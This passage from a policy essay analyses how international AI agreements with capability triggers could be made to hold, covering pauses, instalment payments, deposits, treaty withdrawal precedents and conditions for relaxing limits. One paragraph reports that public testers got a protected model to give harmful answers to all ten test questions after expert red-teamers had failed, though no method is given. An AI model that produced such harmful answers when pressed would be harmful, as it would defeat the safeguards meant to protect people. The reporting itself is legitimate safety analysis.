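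The way Anthropic's pledge ended is probably what carries over best to agreements between states. Anthropic changed the rule while the test result was still ambiguous, rather than declaring that it had crossed a threshold and then openly refusing to pause. A state would need its rival's consent to change a treaty, but it could use the same ambiguity to deny that the trigger had fired.

### Making it easier to comply

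Drafters can make compliance less burdensome or the consequences of cheating worse, but they have to do so before the trigger fires, while the state with longer timelines still thinks it probably won't fire.

The case for starting before the trigger is clearest for verification. A state that has just lost has a strong reason to refuse new inspectors. China and Russia similarly blocked oversight of the sanctions reimposed on Iran. If inspectors are already in the data centres, the state would have to expel them, which everyone would notice. Better detection also means that smaller penalties are enough to deter violations.

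Finke mentions a stronger version, in which the signatories jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any of them could stop a rival's development by withholding its key, so nobody would have to organise sanctions. He doesn't assume that such a system will exist, and without it he thinks a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Governments would find it hard to let a rival hold such a key, especially since the rival might withhold it in an unrelated dispute.

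#### A short first pause

The cost of 100 could represent an indefinite halt that costs 5 a year, discounted at 5 percent. A one-month halt would then cost about 0.4, so even a weak penalty might get the losing side to comply. The parties could use the month to check the evidence and negotiate what comes next, as in MacAskill's plan.

The company pauses suggest this is realistic. Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and the American lead over China is generally six to twelve months. Six weeks would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead. Anthropic has also adopted an automatic pause of just 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News.

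A one-month pause only postpones the commitment problem, because the states will face the same choice when it ends. The state that expects the milestone sooner would also offer much less at signing for one guaranteed month than for a lasting halt.

#### Payments that continue

In the deal with a joint gain, if the rival paid all 80 when the trigger fired, the other state could take the money and resume work. Spreading the payment out is safer for the rival. At the same discount rate, a cost of 60 becomes 3 a year, a benefit of 100 becomes 5 and a payment of 80 becomes 4. The state that holds back then gains 1 each year, and the payments stop if it cheats. With quarterly instalments, the rival would never have more than 1 at risk.

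The amounts would need to be adjustable. If the cost of restraint grew by 20 percent a year, it would rise from 3 to 4.3 by the third year and exceed the payment. The state that expected the milestone earlier might agree to pay more if its own benefit had also grown, but the two states would then have to renegotiate while the restrictions were in force.

Instalments can't make a pure bet work, because one state loses 5 a year from the halt and the other gains only 3. The late-expecting state could instead put a deposit of more than 100 in a neutral country at signing, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. If it expects to comply, or thinks the trigger will never fire, it expects its money back. If it refused to make the deposit, that would be a useful warning. But someone would still have to rule that it had broken the agreement, and the two states would still be tempted to cancel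 the bet by mutual consent.

### How states have left treaties

A losing state may prefer to leave legally. The treaties in Finke's survey set notice periods from three months to two years.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
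| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later indefinite | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed it, and announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone (1985, 1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
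| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months | Nobody withdrew |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, extended by five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; since expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year, with no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody has left |

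Finke gives the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X requires three. Several of the arms treaties let a state withdraw only if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The state judges this itself, so the condition does little to stop a determined government, though other states may reject its reasoning. Many still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

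The survey also shows that a state can stop complying with an agreement without leaving it. Russia suspended New START while accusing the United States of violations. Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the Paris Agreement, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The state that expected the milestone to come later might likewise remain in the agreement while secretly building what it had promised not to build.

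#### Leaving before the trigger fires

A short notice period for withdrawal would let a state leave a bet it was about to lose. Finke's compute cap does not have this problem, because its restrictions apply from the start. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and horizons double every four months. A state that could leave on four months' notice could wait until the best model was just short of 20 hours, give notice, and be out before the trigger fired. It would keep the payment and never face the restrictions. If it had to give a year's notice, it would have to decide when the best model was at five hours and the outcome was much less certain.

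But Finke chose four months because an outsider might start to catch up, and that reason still applies. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. An agreement could require four months' notice if an outsider is catching up and a year or more otherwise. It could also require the departing state to observe the first pause or return its payment if the trigger fires during the notice period.

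General treaty law would offer the losing state little help. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The losing state could hardly claim that the parties did not foresee a milestone they had written into the treaty. Finke thinks states would be most likely to invoke the article if an outsider suddenly had a chance to overtake the signatories.

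### When the restrictions should loosen

The late-expecting state has more reason to comply if it can expect the restrictions to end. Finke compares seven kinds of condition for relaxing restrictions, using four criteria. Accuracy means the restrictions loosen only when the risk has fallen. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two are how much sovereignty the parties keep and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

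| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
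| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A state that signed because it thought the trigger would never fire may not share that fear, and would probably put its sovereignty first.

Most of the conditions can be manipulated. If the limits expire on a fixed date, developers can prepare in advance to race once it arrives. If lifting the limits depends on an absence of incidents, someone who wants to keep them can cause one. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. If the limits last until countries form a single global project, that project would end much of the competition, but any country whose participation was essential could keep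 the limits in force by staying out.

The only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy is progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope. He rates its verifiability "medium", which seems generous given one of his own examples. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too soon.

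Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. His agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to approve the conditions, so that the organisation could not impose ones that were too lax or too strict. If the parties had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke modelled this on the Vienna Convention on ozone, which committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. His agreement differs in that the limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for relaxing them would come later.

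A fixed term would make compliance much easier for the losing side. If the late-expecting state loses 100 from a permanent halt, it loses about 22 from a five-year halt at the same annual rate, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to keep it compliant. The benefit to its rival shrinks in proportion, from 60 to about 13.

Under Finke's terms, extending the restrictions beyond five years requires agreement, so a state that wants to resume development can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the restrictions to lapse. The state that expects the milestone sooner could ask for the limits to continue until both sides agree to loosen them, but then it could keep them in place indefinitely by refusing every proposal. As a compromise, the limits could rise by a fixed amount each year unless both states agreed otherwise.
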